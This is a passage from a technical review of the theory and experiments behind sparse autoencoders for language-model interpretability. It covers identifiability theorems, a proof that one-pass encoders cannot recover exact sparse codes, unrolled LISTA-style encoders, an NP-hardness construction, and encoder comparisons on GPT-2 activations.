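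These limits are low at the size of a language model. For a million random atoms in 4,096 dimensions, with a coherence of 0.125, the random-sign limit of Arora and colleagues is about one active atom if the omitted constant is 1, and the any-sign limit is about three. The algorithm may handle more active atoms than its theorem covers, but *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) concludes that going past $\sqrt m$ "requires new ideas", because alternating methods appear to fail there. It also does not explain why random starting points work for these methods.

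Arora and colleagues also require all active coefficients to have similar sizes. A feature that is weakly present in two activations adds less to their inner product than the interference does, so the algorithm would not link them.

### A training method with a recovery guarantee

An SAE can't use these algorithms directly, because gradient descent has to produce both the dictionary and the encoder. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the features are identifiable and an SAE training method can find them. The codes must be non-negative, the number of active features must stay constant as $n$ grows, and the atoms must be nearly perpendicular. Each feature must have substantial average strength when active. Among the samples that contain one feature, the share that also contains any particular other feature must be far below $1/\sqrt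 n$.

Any other dictionary that satisfies these conditions and fits the same data must either match the true dictionary or split some of its features into several atoms. The theorem does not assume that $n$ is known in advance. For each feature, the proof constructs a linear combination of activations that nearly isolates it.

The limit on co-occurrence is very strict for language. With a million features, each feature must appear in far fewer than 0.1% of the samples that contain any one other feature, but "animal" appears in 100% of the samples that contain "dog". Such pairs seem to be common. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found 114,762 parent–child pairs among the 131,072 latents of an SAE trained on a Gemini text-embedding model, including chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns. In a synthetic test by Chen and colleagues, with 256 features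 in 48 dimensions, the share of recovered features fell sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%.

Their training method, *bias adaptation*, has no sparsity penalty. It adjusts the constant added to each latent's input until the latent is active on a chosen share of the samples. When the constant is negative, only activations well aligned with the latent's row can make the latent active. If the row starts unusually close to $d_i$, most of these activations contain feature $i$, and gradient descent moves the row even closer to $d_i$.

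The recovery theorem covers a simplified version with random Gaussian atoms, a fixed constant and such a small output scale that the latents train independently. Some latent must then start close enough to each feature by luck, which requires about

$$n\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{1/h^2}$$

latents, where $f$ is the target share of active samples and $h$ measures the feature's typical strength in a code of length 1. If $k$ features are active at equal strength, $1/h^2 = k$. For 384 features, three of them active, and $f = 1\%$, the formula gives 384 million latents. With 34 active features, the factor multiplying $n$ would be $10^{68}$.

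In practice, far fewer latents are enough. Chen and colleagues used about 1,000 in an experiment of the smaller size. When latents train together, one that has learned a feature removes it from the reconstruction error, so the others move towards different features. The theorem does not cover this interaction. It also guarantees only that some latent aligns with each feature, not which latents those are.

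The theorem also requires all features to be equally common up to a logarithmic factor. The basic method recovered markedly fewer synthetic features when half of them were less than 0.3 times as common as the rest. A version with several groups of latents, each with its own target share, still recovered many of the rare features when they were less than 0.1 times as common as the rest. Chen and colleagues also applied this version to the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, where they could measure reconstruction, sparsity and agreement between runs but had no true features to compare with.

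### Shrinking and vanishing features

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* analyses a simpler SAE with a tied encoder and no constants or sparsity penalty. It argues that even the optimal encoder outputs values that are too small for some features and misses others. One of its examples has three features in two dimensions, at 120° to one another, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. An encoder whose rows equal the true atoms outputs 0.3, 0 and 0.

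Superposition and the encoder each cause part of this failure. The three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 therefore produce the same activation, and no solver could determine from the activation that the third feature was present. But a sparse solver restricted to non-negative weights would find this two-atom code and keep the second feature, which the encoder loses.

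Both problems disappear if only one feature is active at a time, which is the case the paper's recovery theorem covers. This case is far from the working model used for language models. If features were active independently, with 34 active on average, the chance of at most one being active would be less than one in ten trillion.

The theorems also need stronger assumptions than the paper gives. According to one, the true dictionary minimises the loss whenever the features form opposite pairs or regular polygons and the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features. The triangle is a counterexample, because its true atoms leave some error, while four latents along two perpendicular directions and their opposites leave none. The uniqueness theorem for extremely sparse features fails if the true features are such a set of four, since any rotated copy also has zero loss. An L1 penalty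 would favour the true set, because the rotated atoms need two latents for most activations that contain a single feature.

The experiments support a link between sparsity and recovery. With 200 true features in 20 dimensions, making the features sparser reduced how many of them activated the same latent. The paper also proposes giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix many features. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, a weighted loss raised automated interpretability scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points. These scores measure how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a verbal description, not whether the latent matches a true feature.

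### Conditions on the learned codes

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines identifiability as agreement between two independently trained SAEs, because the true features of a real language model are unknown. Two SAEs can agree on the dictionary and still produce different codes. The paper proves that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. In the pentagon example, one encoder can represent an activation with atoms 1 and 3, while another represents the same activation with atom 2.

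Their positive theorem replaces restricted isometry with an approximate version that considers only the supports in the data. The atoms in the combined supports of any two independently drawn codes must preserve the squared lengths of codes up to a factor between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$. The theorem also requires that every atom is sometimes the only one shared by two observed supports, that any two atoms sometimes occur in separate, non-overlapping supports, and that strengths vary over a region of positive volume. If two SAEs meet these conditions and have a reconstruction error of at most $\varepsilon$ on almost every input, their dictionaries and codes agree up to order, sign and an error that vanishes as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

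The relaxed isometry condition still limits how similar any two active atoms can be, because the two codes are drawn independently and any two atoms that are ever active will sometimes appear in the same union. A single pair with an inner product of 0.9 therefore forces $\delta$ to be at least 0.9. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that trained SAEs often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, which would push $\delta$ close to 1. They remove the need for such pairs by allowing negative coefficients and keeping the $k$ largest in absolute value. A hierarchy also violates the condition on shared atoms if the SAE represents it faithfully, since two supports that share "dog" also share "animal".

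Reconstruction error is another obstacle. On Pythia-160M, with activations scaled to length 1, the SAEs had a mean squared error of 0.15 to 0.18, so we can infer little about them from results for the limit of zero error.

Nelson and colleagues check the isometry condition by measuring how much a group of $2k$ atoms stretches or shrinks codes along each of its $2k$ principal directions. They square each stretch factor, subtract 1, and average the squares of the results. On Pythia-160M, where $k = 40$ and the average covers 80 directions, a training penalty reduced it from 0.183 to 0.114. If the atoms cancel to zero along one direction, that adds only 1/80, or 0.0125, to the average, so a low average does not establish that $\delta$ is below 1.

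Their synthetic data had 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. With signed coefficients and an ordinary one-pass encoder, matched atoms from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.935, but the sets of active latents overlapped by 49%. The overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Using orthogonal matching pursuit with the same dictionaries raised the overlap to 91%. Training with a five-step encoder and the isometry penalty raised it to 99.7%.

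On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error, but its overlap was 38%, compared with 63% for the signed one-pass encoder without the penalty. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower overlap to optimisation difficulties. It is also consistent with real activations violating the assumptions, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Recovering the most common features first

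Peng and colleagues assume that every representation $y$ is exactly $Dx$, where $x$ is non-negative and $k$-sparse, and $D$ never shrinks a $2k$-sparse code below a fixed fraction of its length. They call the true features *atomic*. Their first theorem extends uniqueness to alternative dictionaries of different sizes. No dictionary that satisfies the same length condition and fits all the representations exactly can use fewer than $k$ atoms per input. Any such dictionary with fewer than $n$ atoms must use at least $2k$ on some inputs.

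This theorem needs extremely rich data. For every set of $k$ atoms, the observed codes must not fit into any finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. A finite set of codes always fits into finitely many lines, so for $k \ge 2$ no finite data set meets the condition exactly. The condition is an idealisation of having all possible inputs, and hierarchical features would violate it even then, because no input activates "dog" without "animal".

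The second theorem, the *recovery principle*, concerns a dictionary with only $n' < n$ atoms. Let $q_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(n')$ be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the $n'$ most common. If every input has exactly $k$ active features, no feature always accompanies another, and the strengths vary over their whole range, the learned dictionary recovers every feature for which

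$$q_i \ge C\,T(n'),$$

where $C$ does not depend on $n$ or $n'$. A larger SAE should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

The theorem guarantees only a small number of features. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, that number is $\sqrt{n'}$, up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, this is 64 for an SAE with 4,096 latents and 362 for one with 131,072.

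A third theorem covers simple hierarchies, with one parent and two children per family. Let "animal" have strength $a$ and "dog" strength $b$. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$a\,d_1 + b\,d_2 = (a + \lambda b)\,d_1 + b\,(d_2 - \lambda d_1),$$

so the data do not determine the direction for "dog". But both versions activate "animal" and "dog" on the same inputs, and the theorem guarantees recovery of these activation patterns for sufficiently common families. A negative $\lambda$ could silence "animal" on dogs, as in the earlier example where the two strengths were equal. Peng and colleagues exclude this by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent, since $a + \lambda b$ would then sometimes be negative.

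They tested the theory with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different data sets shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

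They also looked for known hierarchies of word prefixes, cities and species, and recovered them best at the two largest SAE sizes. The latent for the prefix "a" became less accurate as the SAE grew, then improved. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest one, so too low a $k$ probably caused it.

The matches fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence that atomic features exist. About 2,900 of the 4,096 directions persisted, far more than the theorem guarantees under the example frequencies, so either the bound is loose or something else also makes SAEs agree. Two SAEs with the same objective can reach the same wrong optimum. Finding the same directions across data sets makes such an error less likely but doesn't rule it out, since "dog" accompanies "animal" in every data set. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the predictions on the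 internal activations of language models, which most SAE research studies.

The recovery principle also assumes that the SAE's loss is within a constant factor of the best possible loss, even if only per-sample inference can find the codes that achieve it. If the dictionary has room for every atomic feature, the best loss is zero, and so is any constant multiple of it. A one-pass encoder would then have to reconstruct every input perfectly for the theorem to apply.

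## What a one-pass encoder cannot compute

When a network has more features than dimensions and its features combine freely, no one-pass encoder can output the true code of every activation, even if the decoder contains the true dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues prove this for codes with up to $k \ge 2$ active features. They assume the dictionary satisfies restricted isometry, so an iterative solver could recover each code. The failure is therefore due to the encoder alone, and is an amortisation gap measured against the true code.

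### The theorem and its proof

The most important case for SAEs has non-negative codes and the encoder $\hat x = \operatorname{ReLU}(Wy)$. Because $y = Dx$, the inputs to the ReLU, called *pre-activations*, are $Px$, where $P = WD$. Feature $j$, at strength 1, adds $P_{ij}$ to the pre-activation of latent $i$. The proof has four steps.

1. $P$ is an $n \times n$ matrix, but $D$ has only $m$ rows, so the rank of $P$ is at most $m$.
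2. Suppose only feature $j$ is active, at strength 1. Latent $j$ must output 1 and every other latent must output 0. Hence $P_{jj} = 1$, and $P_{ij} \le 0$ for every other latent $i$.
3. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ are both active at strength 1. Latent $i$ must still output 1. Its pre-activation is the sum of the two separate contributions, $1 + P_{ij}$, so $P_{ij} = 0$.
4. Any two features can occur together, so every off-diagonal entry is zero and $P$ is the identity matrix. The identity has rank $n$, which is larger than $m$, and this contradicts step 1.

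The ReLU helps in step 2, because a latent that should be inactive still outputs zero when the interference is negative, but not in step 3, because an active latent's output includes all the interference.

O'Neill and colleagues state the theorem for codes with positive or negative coefficients and require the encoder to recover only the magnitude of each coefficient. A ReLU encoder fails to do this for a simpler reason, which is that the codes $x$ and $-x$ have opposite pre-activations and the ReLU sets one of each pair to zero.

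They also state, without proof, that the theorem extends to encoders with biases. To prove this, we can add a constant $c_i$ to latent $i$. Step 2 then gives $P_{ii} + c_i = 1$ and step 3 gives $P_{ii} + P_{ij} + c_i = 1$, so $P_{ij}$ is again zero. Latent $i$ must be inactive when only feature $j$ is active, so $c_i \le 0$ and $P_{ii} \ge 1$. $P$ is therefore diagonal with no zeros on its diagonal, so its rank is still $n$.

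TopK and JumpReLU have the same limitation, because they also pass the pre-activations of active latents through unchanged. If the strengths $x_i$ and $x_j$ vary independently, $P_{ii}x_i + P_{ij}x_j + c_i$ can equal $x_i$ for all their values only if $P_{ii} = 1$ and $P_{ij} = 0$.

The proof depends on which features occur together. If features $i$ and $j$ never occur together, $P_{ij}$ can stay negative and the rank of $P$ can be lower than $n$. This is why a ReLU layer can exactly recover two features that are stored as opposite directions and never active at once, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

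### Three atoms in a plane

The smallest example has three atoms in two dimensions, 120° apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

At most two of the three features are active at a time, with non-negative strengths. As in the earlier triangle example, changing all three strengths by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged, so restricted isometry fails. The activation still determines the code, because only one non-negative code has a strength of zero. That code also has the smallest total strength, so basis pursuit restricted to non-negative strengths always finds it.

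The true coefficient of atom 1 is

$$x_1 = \operatorname{ReLU}\!\left(y_1 + \frac{|y_2|}{\sqrt3}\right).$$

To check this, let $y = a\,d_1 + b\,d_2$. Then $y_1 = a - b/2$ and $|y_2|/\sqrt3 = b/2$, which sum to $a$. The same holds with $d_3$ in place of $d_2$. If only atoms 2 and 3 are active, the sum is the negative of the smaller strength, so the ReLU returns zero.

A network with one hidden layer can compute this formula exactly, because $|y_2| = \operatorname{ReLU}(y_2) + \operatorname{ReLU}(-y_2)$. Six hidden units are enough for all three coefficients. For each atom, two units compute the positive and negative parts of the component of $y$ perpendicular to that atom, and $y_1$ is a weighted sum of the six outputs.

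A latent computed by a single linear map and a ReLU cannot even detect when atom 1 is active. The latent is active on a half-plane, whose boundary the bias can shift. Atom 1 is active for every direction within 120° of $d_1$, and this 240° region is not convex. Atom 1 is active in both $0.2\,d_1 + d_2$ and $0.2\,d_1 + d_3$, but their average is $0.3\,d_2 + 0.3\,d_3$, where atom 1 is absent. Any half-plane that contains the first two points also contains their average, so the latent is wrong on at least one of the three.

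If the encoder's rows equal the atoms, the activation $y = 0.4\,d_1 + d_2$ gives pre-activations of −0.1, 0.8 and −0.7. The encoder therefore misses atom 1 and gives atom 2 a strength of 0.8 instead of 1. In general, it misses the weaker of two active atoms whenever that atom is less than half as strong as the other. If both strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this happens for half of all two-atom activations.

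TopK with $k = 2$ does better because the two largest pre-activations in the example, 0.8 and −0.1, belong to the right atoms. With this dictionary, TopK finds the right pair whenever two atoms are active. The values are still wrong, as the theorem implies, but a least-squares fit on the chosen pair would correct them to 1 and 0.4.

The failure to find the support also depends on the strengths varying. If every active atom has strength 1, then $y_1$ is 1 or 0.5 when atom 1 is present and at most 0 when it is absent, so a threshold of 0.25 is always right. In larger systems with too few dimensions, thresholds can fail even when all strengths are equal. Garg and colleagues prove that, for $k < \sqrt n$, their lower bound for linear decoding also holds when features are either on or off and the decoder only has to find the support, using one threshold per feature.

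Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that the same geometry is a problem for *linear probes*, classifiers that apply one linear threshold to an activation. The condition $x_1 > 0$ has a flat boundary in the space of codes, but superposition can bend that boundary in the space of activations. They also describe a test in which the training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never features 1 and 3 together.

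With the three atoms above, $\operatorname{ReLU}(y_1 + y_2/\sqrt3)$ gives the exact coefficient of atom 1 on all such training data. On the new combination $a\,d_1 + c\,d_3$, it gives $\max(a - c, 0)$, so it misses atom 1 completely whenever $c \ge a$. A latent that is exact on its training data can therefore fail on new combinations.

### Why some proofs show that ReLU encoders succeed

Two earlier papers prove that a one-pass encoder can find the active features. Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, study a tied ReLU encoder whose rows each lie within a distance $\delta$ of the corresponding true atom. Strengths lie between $a$ and $b$ with mean $\bar x$, and the dictionary has coherence $\mu$. An active feature of strength $x_j$ then adds at most $(\delta+\mu)x_j$ to the pre-activation of any other latent. The encoder subtracts

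$$2\bar x\,k(\delta+\mu)$$

from every pre-activation, which is twice the bound on the average interference. If the weakest strength $a$ is large enough to survive this subtraction, active latents stay on. An inactive latent stays off with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-2k\bar x^2/(b-a)^2}$.

For some distributions of strengths, this encoder never makes a mistake about the support. For example, the paper's simulations draw strengths uniformly between 1 and 10, with a mean of 5.5. The interference is then at most $10k(\delta+\mu)$, which is less than the $11k(\delta+\mu)$ that the theorem's encoder subtracts. (The simulations subtract less.) But this guarantee holds only for very small $k$. Even if the encoder's rows equal the true atoms, the proof requires $21k\mu \le 1$. With a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the lowest possible coherence is 0.0156, which allows at most three active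 features.

Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018) obtain a similar result under different conditions in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*. For non-negative codes, they require $\mu \le \delta/k$ and $k$ at most of the order of $1/\delta^2$. Together, these limit $k$ to the order of $\mu^{-2/3}$, or 16 at the same coherence if the omitted constant is 1. They call the limit on $k$ "rather restrictive" and suggest that it may come from their analysis. When coefficients have random signs, interference tends to cancel, and an encoder that zeroes small values can handle up to about $m/\ln m$ active features.

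They also prove that if the rows start close enough to the true atoms, gradient descent shrinks the distance between them by a constant factor per step until the rows reach a small neighbourhood of the true dictionary. The proof assumes unlimited samples and a number of atoms that is at most a constant multiple of $m$.

O'Neill and colleagues explain that these results are local and probabilistic, so they do not contradict their theorem. An encoder that starts near the true dictionary can be right on most codes from a given distribution and still fail on others. Starting there does not exempt it from the theorem, because the rank argument covers every choice of $W$, including rows that equal the true atoms. More importantly, Rangamani and colleagues and Nguyen, Wong and Hegde prove that the encoder finds the right support, whereas the theorem also requires the right strengths. An encoder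 can find every support and still get strengths wrong, because interference between active features remains in the output.

The theorem does not state how large the errors must be, but the rank of $P$ puts a lower bound on their typical size. If every latent responds to its own feature at full strength, so that $P_{ii} = 1$, the root-mean-square size of the other entries is at least the Welch bound, which is 0.019 for 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions. The bound applies to this average as well as to the largest overlap, and it holds even if the encoder rows differ from the atoms. If 34 features are active at strength 1 and their interference adds up like independent random errors, a typical pre-activation has an error of at least about 0.11. With errors of about that size, a threshold of 0.5 would nearly always give the right support, but features with strengths around 0.1 would be indistinguishable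 from the interference. The theorem is therefore compatible with a one-pass encoder that works well for strong features.

### Unrolled encoders

An encoder can escape the rank argument by making more than one pass. The NYU group that developed the best-known method had first tried a single-layer encoder, which generally did not predict sparse codes. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, then built the encoder from the steps of an iterative solver. One step of ISTA can be written as

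$$x_{t+1} = S_\tau(Ay + Bx_t), \qquad A = 2\eta D^\top, \quad B = I - 2\eta D^\top D.$$

This has the form of a neural network layer, with two matrices followed by a threshold. *LISTA*, or learned ISTA, uses a small, fixed number of these steps as layers and trains $A$, $B$ and the thresholds by gradient descent. The matrix $B$ lets latents affect one another. If two atoms overlap and one already accounts for part of the activation, $B$ lowers the other's coefficient. Gregor and LeCun call this approximate "explaining away". A related version, based on a solver that updates one coefficient at a time, needed a tenth of that solver's computation to reach the same approximation error.

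The three-atom example shows how the later passes help. With $2\eta = 1$, no sparsity penalty and non-negative weights, the successive codes for $y = 0.4\,d_1 + d_2$ are as follows.

| Pass | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.95 | 0 |
| True code | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

The first pass is the same as the one-pass encoder, so it misses atom 1. It leaves $0.4\,d_1 + 0.2\,d_2$ unexplained. Atom 1 has a positive inner product of 0.3 with this remainder, so the second pass finds it.

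Step 3 of the proof no longer applies, because it requires the pre-activations for two features together to equal the sum of the pre-activations for each feature alone. From the second pass on, the pre-activations also depend on $x_1$, the output of the first ReLU, which is not additive.

In *Maximal Sparsity with Deep Networks?*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2016) analyse how much learned matrices can improve on the original solver. They start from *iterative hard thresholding*, which takes the same gradient step as ISTA but then keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients, as a TopK encoder does. If the restricted isometry constant $\delta_{3k}$ is below $1/\sqrt{32}$, or about 0.18, the error after $t$ iterations is at most $2^{-t}$ times the length of the true code, so ten iterations reduce it to less than a thousandth of that length.

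For a layer to return every true code unchanged, $B$ must equal $I - AD$, which leaves only $A$ to be learned. Xin and colleagues show that a learned $A$ can have the same effect as transforming the activations and rescaling the atoms before the solver runs. The guarantee then depends on the best restricted isometry constant that any such transformation can achieve. For example, atoms that share a large common component and otherwise point in random directions are nearly parallel, so the original solver has no guarantee. A transformation that shrinks the common component makes them nearly perpendicular.

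Using the same transformation at every layer is not always enough to guarantee recovery. Xin and colleagues describe a dictionary with tight clusters of similar atoms, for which the layers need different weights. Language model features may form such clusters. For example, the features for "Christmas" and "December" might belong to the same one.

Xin and colleagues train their networks on activations with known codes, but the codes for a real language model's activations are not known. Vompa's *IHT-SAE* does not need known codes because it trains the whole network to reconstruct activations. It adds iterations of hard thresholding to a TopK encoder. These iterations correct the code using the decoder's dictionary and learned step sizes, and each takes about as much computation as one pass through an ordinary TopK SAE.

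### Fixed dictionaries and unlimited training

A network with six hidden units solves the three-atom problem, so the one-pass encoder does not fail on it for lack of computing time. NP-hardness is about computing time, but the earlier proofs let the dictionary vary. They therefore do not rule out a fast encoder for one fixed dictionary, which the designer of an SAE could in principle spend years training.

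Every dictionary has an encoder that gives the sparsest codes. The encoder could store a least-squares formula for every support and compare the results, but at realistic sizes there are far too many supports. The important question is therefore whether every dictionary has such an encoder whose size grows only polynomially with $m$ and $n$.

Coding theorists have studied sparse inference with bits instead of real numbers. A receiver gets a string of bits in which a few have flipped. Multiplying the string by the matrix $H$ that defines the code, with arithmetic modulo 2, gives $s = He$, where $e$ has a 1 at each flipped bit. The decoder looks for the $e$ with the fewest 1s that satisfies $He = s$. *Inapproximability of Finding Sparse Vectors in Codes, Subspaces, and Lattices* (2024) proves that coming within any constant factor of the smallest number of flips is NP-hard when the code is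 part of the input.

In 1990, Bruck and Naor showed that some codes have no polynomial-time decoder, even if the designer knows the code in advance and can preprocess it for as long as desired, unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. The hierarchy is a series of ever larger complexity classes built on top of NP, and most complexity theorists believe it does not collapse.

A brief literature search found no published theorem that extends this result to exact sparse codes with real numbers, though one may exist. The lower bound by Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan comes close, because it also fixes one matrix for each problem size, but it concerns prediction from noisy data.

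For exact codes, a short construction gives the real-valued result. It starts from exact cover with three-element sets, which is NP-hard: given $q$ elements and a list of allowed triples, decide whether some of these triples form an exact cover. The dictionary has one row for each element and one row for each possible triple $T$, whether allowed or not. It has two atoms for each triple:

- $u_T$ has a 1 in the rows of the three elements of $T$ and a 1 in the row of $T$ itself.
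- $v_T$ has a 1 only in the row of $T$.

The activation has a 1 in every element row, a 1 in the row of each allowed triple and zeros elsewhere. Each allowed triple's row needs at least one atom, so a code needs at least as many atoms as there are allowed triples. A code with exactly that number uses either $u_T$ or $v_T$ for each allowed triple, with weight 1, and no atoms for the others. Each element row then adds up to 1 only if the triples with $u_T$ cover every element exactly once. Conversely, any exact cover gives such a code. An exact cover therefore exists if and only if the sparsest code has as many atoms as there are allowed triples.

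The dictionary depends only on $q$. With six elements, it has 40 atoms in 26 dimensions, whichever triples are allowed. The activation encodes the whole problem instance. If training, however long, produced a polynomial-size encoder for each of these dictionaries, polynomial-size circuits could solve every problem in NP, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse by a theorem of Karp and Lipton.

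An unrolled encoder can handle the three atoms, but NP-hardness adds a limit that extra layers do not remove. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no family of polynomial-size encoders gives the sparsest code for every dictionary and activation, even with unlimited training.

The dictionaries in this construction are unlike those for which recovery is provably easy. Groups of eight atoms cancel exactly, and the number of active atoms can be almost as large as $m$. *Sparse Approximation is Provably Hard under Coherent Dictionaries* (Çivril, 2017) suggests that much less overlap may be enough to make the problem hard. Known algorithms have guarantees when the coherence is at most of order $1/k$, and Çivril argues from standard conjectures that this may be the best possible.

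A single pair of similar atoms can put an SAE's dictionary outside this range, but that alone does not make its codes hard to find. Çivril's argument, like the older proofs, allows the dictionary to vary with the problem. A trained SAE's dictionary is fixed, and nobody has shown that the SAE's activations can encode hard problems for that dictionary.

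## What stronger inference gains in practice

The proof that a one-pass encoder must fail on some activations does not give the size of the loss on typical ones. O'Neill and colleagues measured that loss on synthetic data, where they knew the true codes, and then compared encoders on activations of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They tested three stronger methods against an SAE:

- A *multilayer encoder* has a hidden layer of $H$ units between the activation and the code. It is still amortised.
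- *Sparse coding* minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty by gradient descent, separately for each activation, and learns its own dictionary.
- *Inference-time optimisation* (ITO) keeps the dictionary of a trained SAE and solves for each code afresh.

### Synthetic data

In the basic test, 3 of 16 features are active in 8 dimensions. The bare formula $k\ln(n/k)$ gives a requirement of 5.0 dimensions, so 8 is enough. With the constant of 2 from the experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the requirement rises to 10, so an L1 solver should fail on some activations. An exhaustive search over the 560 possible supports would still find every code, provided the dictionary has spark above 6. The score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average absolute correlation between each true coefficient and its matched latent, where 1 is perfect.

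In the first setting, the encoders train on the true codes as targets, so a poor score cannot come from a bad dictionary or from a sparsity penalty that favours the wrong answer. The widest multilayer encoder, with $H = 1{,}024$, finished about 0.1 above the SAE. Multilayer encoders of every width passed the SAE's final score at about the same total compute.

O'Neill and colleagues repeated this test with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions. The formula gives 78 dimensions, or 156 with the constant of 2, so 200 is enough either way. The gap was slightly larger, and the multilayer encoders overtook the SAE at about $3 \times 10^{14}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs, counting each multiplication and each addition). By the paper's own formulas, the whole training run takes only about $5 \times 10^{13}$ to $1.7 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs, depending on $H$. The reported total must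 therefore include other work, and it is more useful for comparing encoders than as an absolute measure of compute.

The second setting returns to the smaller size and fixes the decoder to the true dictionary. Multilayer encoders with 32 and 256 hidden units both scored nearly 10% above the SAE, and ITO scored highest. However, as the paper describes them, the SAE and the multilayer encoders minimised only the squared error, while ITO also had an L1 penalty. With 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, many dense codes reconstruct an activation perfectly, so part of ITO's lead may come from the penalty.

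In the third setting, the methods learn both the codes and the dictionary from 1,024 training samples. Sparse coding scored over 10% above the other methods on the codes, while the multilayer encoders were only slightly ahead of the SAE. On the dictionary, sparse coding and the multilayer encoders beat the SAE by about 10%. The formula $k\ln(n/k)$ covers only part of this task, because it assumes a known dictionary. Under Hillar and Sommer's argument, guaranteeing a unique dictionary of this size takes 2,240 samples, although far fewer may be enough if the codes are random.

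O'Neill and colleagues also varied $m$, $n$ and $k$ in this third setting. Sparse coding beat the SAE almost everywhere, and its advantage was largest where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible. An amortisation gap should produce this pattern, because the iterative solver also fails when there are too few dimensions.

The best scores were only about 0.6 with known codes and 0.75 with a known dictionary. This may be partly because the true coefficients come from a standard normal distribution, so half are negative, and a ReLU cannot output negative numbers. A latent that copied every positive coefficient exactly and was otherwise zero would have a correlation of only 0.73 with its feature. This limitation affects the SAE and the multilayer encoders equally, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

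The results also depend on how common each feature is. When a few features were much more common than the rest, the multilayer encoders' score with known codes rose to about 0.8. But when the methods had to learn everything, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, and sparse coding's lead shrank.

O'Neill and colleagues used a basic implementation of sparse coding. A standard library method that solves the Lasso with least angle regression clearly outperformed it, the SAE and the multilayer encoders. The main results therefore probably understate the possible gains from per-sample inference on problems of this size.

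### GPT-2 activations

For the test on GPT-2 Small, O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on 406 million tokens of web text. Each method learned 16,896 atoms for the 768-dimensional activations at layer 9.

| Method | Normalised squared error | L0 | Dead latents | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE (ReLU) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Multilayer encoder, $H = 8{,}448$ | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
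| Sparse coding, 100 steps per batch | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

At the SAE's L0, $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 220, well below the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations. An iterative solver should therefore have enough dimensions to work with if GPT-2's features resemble random directions.

The multilayer encoder had a lower error than the SAE while using fewer latents per activation. Sparse coding is harder to judge because it used about half as many latents as the SAE, and the comparison does not include an SAE at the same L0. None of its coefficients was exactly zero, so its L0 counts only those above $10^{-5}$. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they had not optimised the method for this scale, and that the number of steps, sparsity level and cut-off all need more study.

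The interpretability scores come from GPT-4o. For each of 500 random latents per method, one copy of GPT-4o wrote a description based on the ten tokens that activated the latent most strongly and the output words the latent promoted or suppressed. A second copy used the description to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The score is the F1 score of these predictions, which combines the share of predicted activations that are real with the share of real activations predicted.

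The test used at least five activating and five non-activating examples per latent. Answering "active" every time on a balanced set gives an F1 score of 0.67, so the median of about 0.6 for the SAE and sparse coding suggests that many of their descriptions were of little use. The multilayer encoder's 0.83 is clearly better. However, the reported Kruskal–Wallis significance test either contains an error or used more data than the paper describes, because its statistic is 1,856 and 1,500 scores cannot give a value above 1,499.

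O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an encoder need not be simple to be interpretable, but they have no explanation for the multilayer encoder's lead. They did not test TopK or JumpReLU, and they based the descriptions only on the strongest activations. The result does not settle Bricken and colleagues' worry that a strong method might find features the network does not use, because a description can predict a latent's activity well even if GPT-2 does not use that latent's direction.

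### Replacing the encoder after training

Each method in the GPT-2 test learned its own dictionary, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of better codes from that of better atoms. Applying ITO to a trained SAE isolates the effect of the codes because the dictionary stays fixed. Smith (2024) tested this, mainly on a one-layer language model, in *Replacing SAE Encoders with Inference-Time Optimisation*, part of a progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

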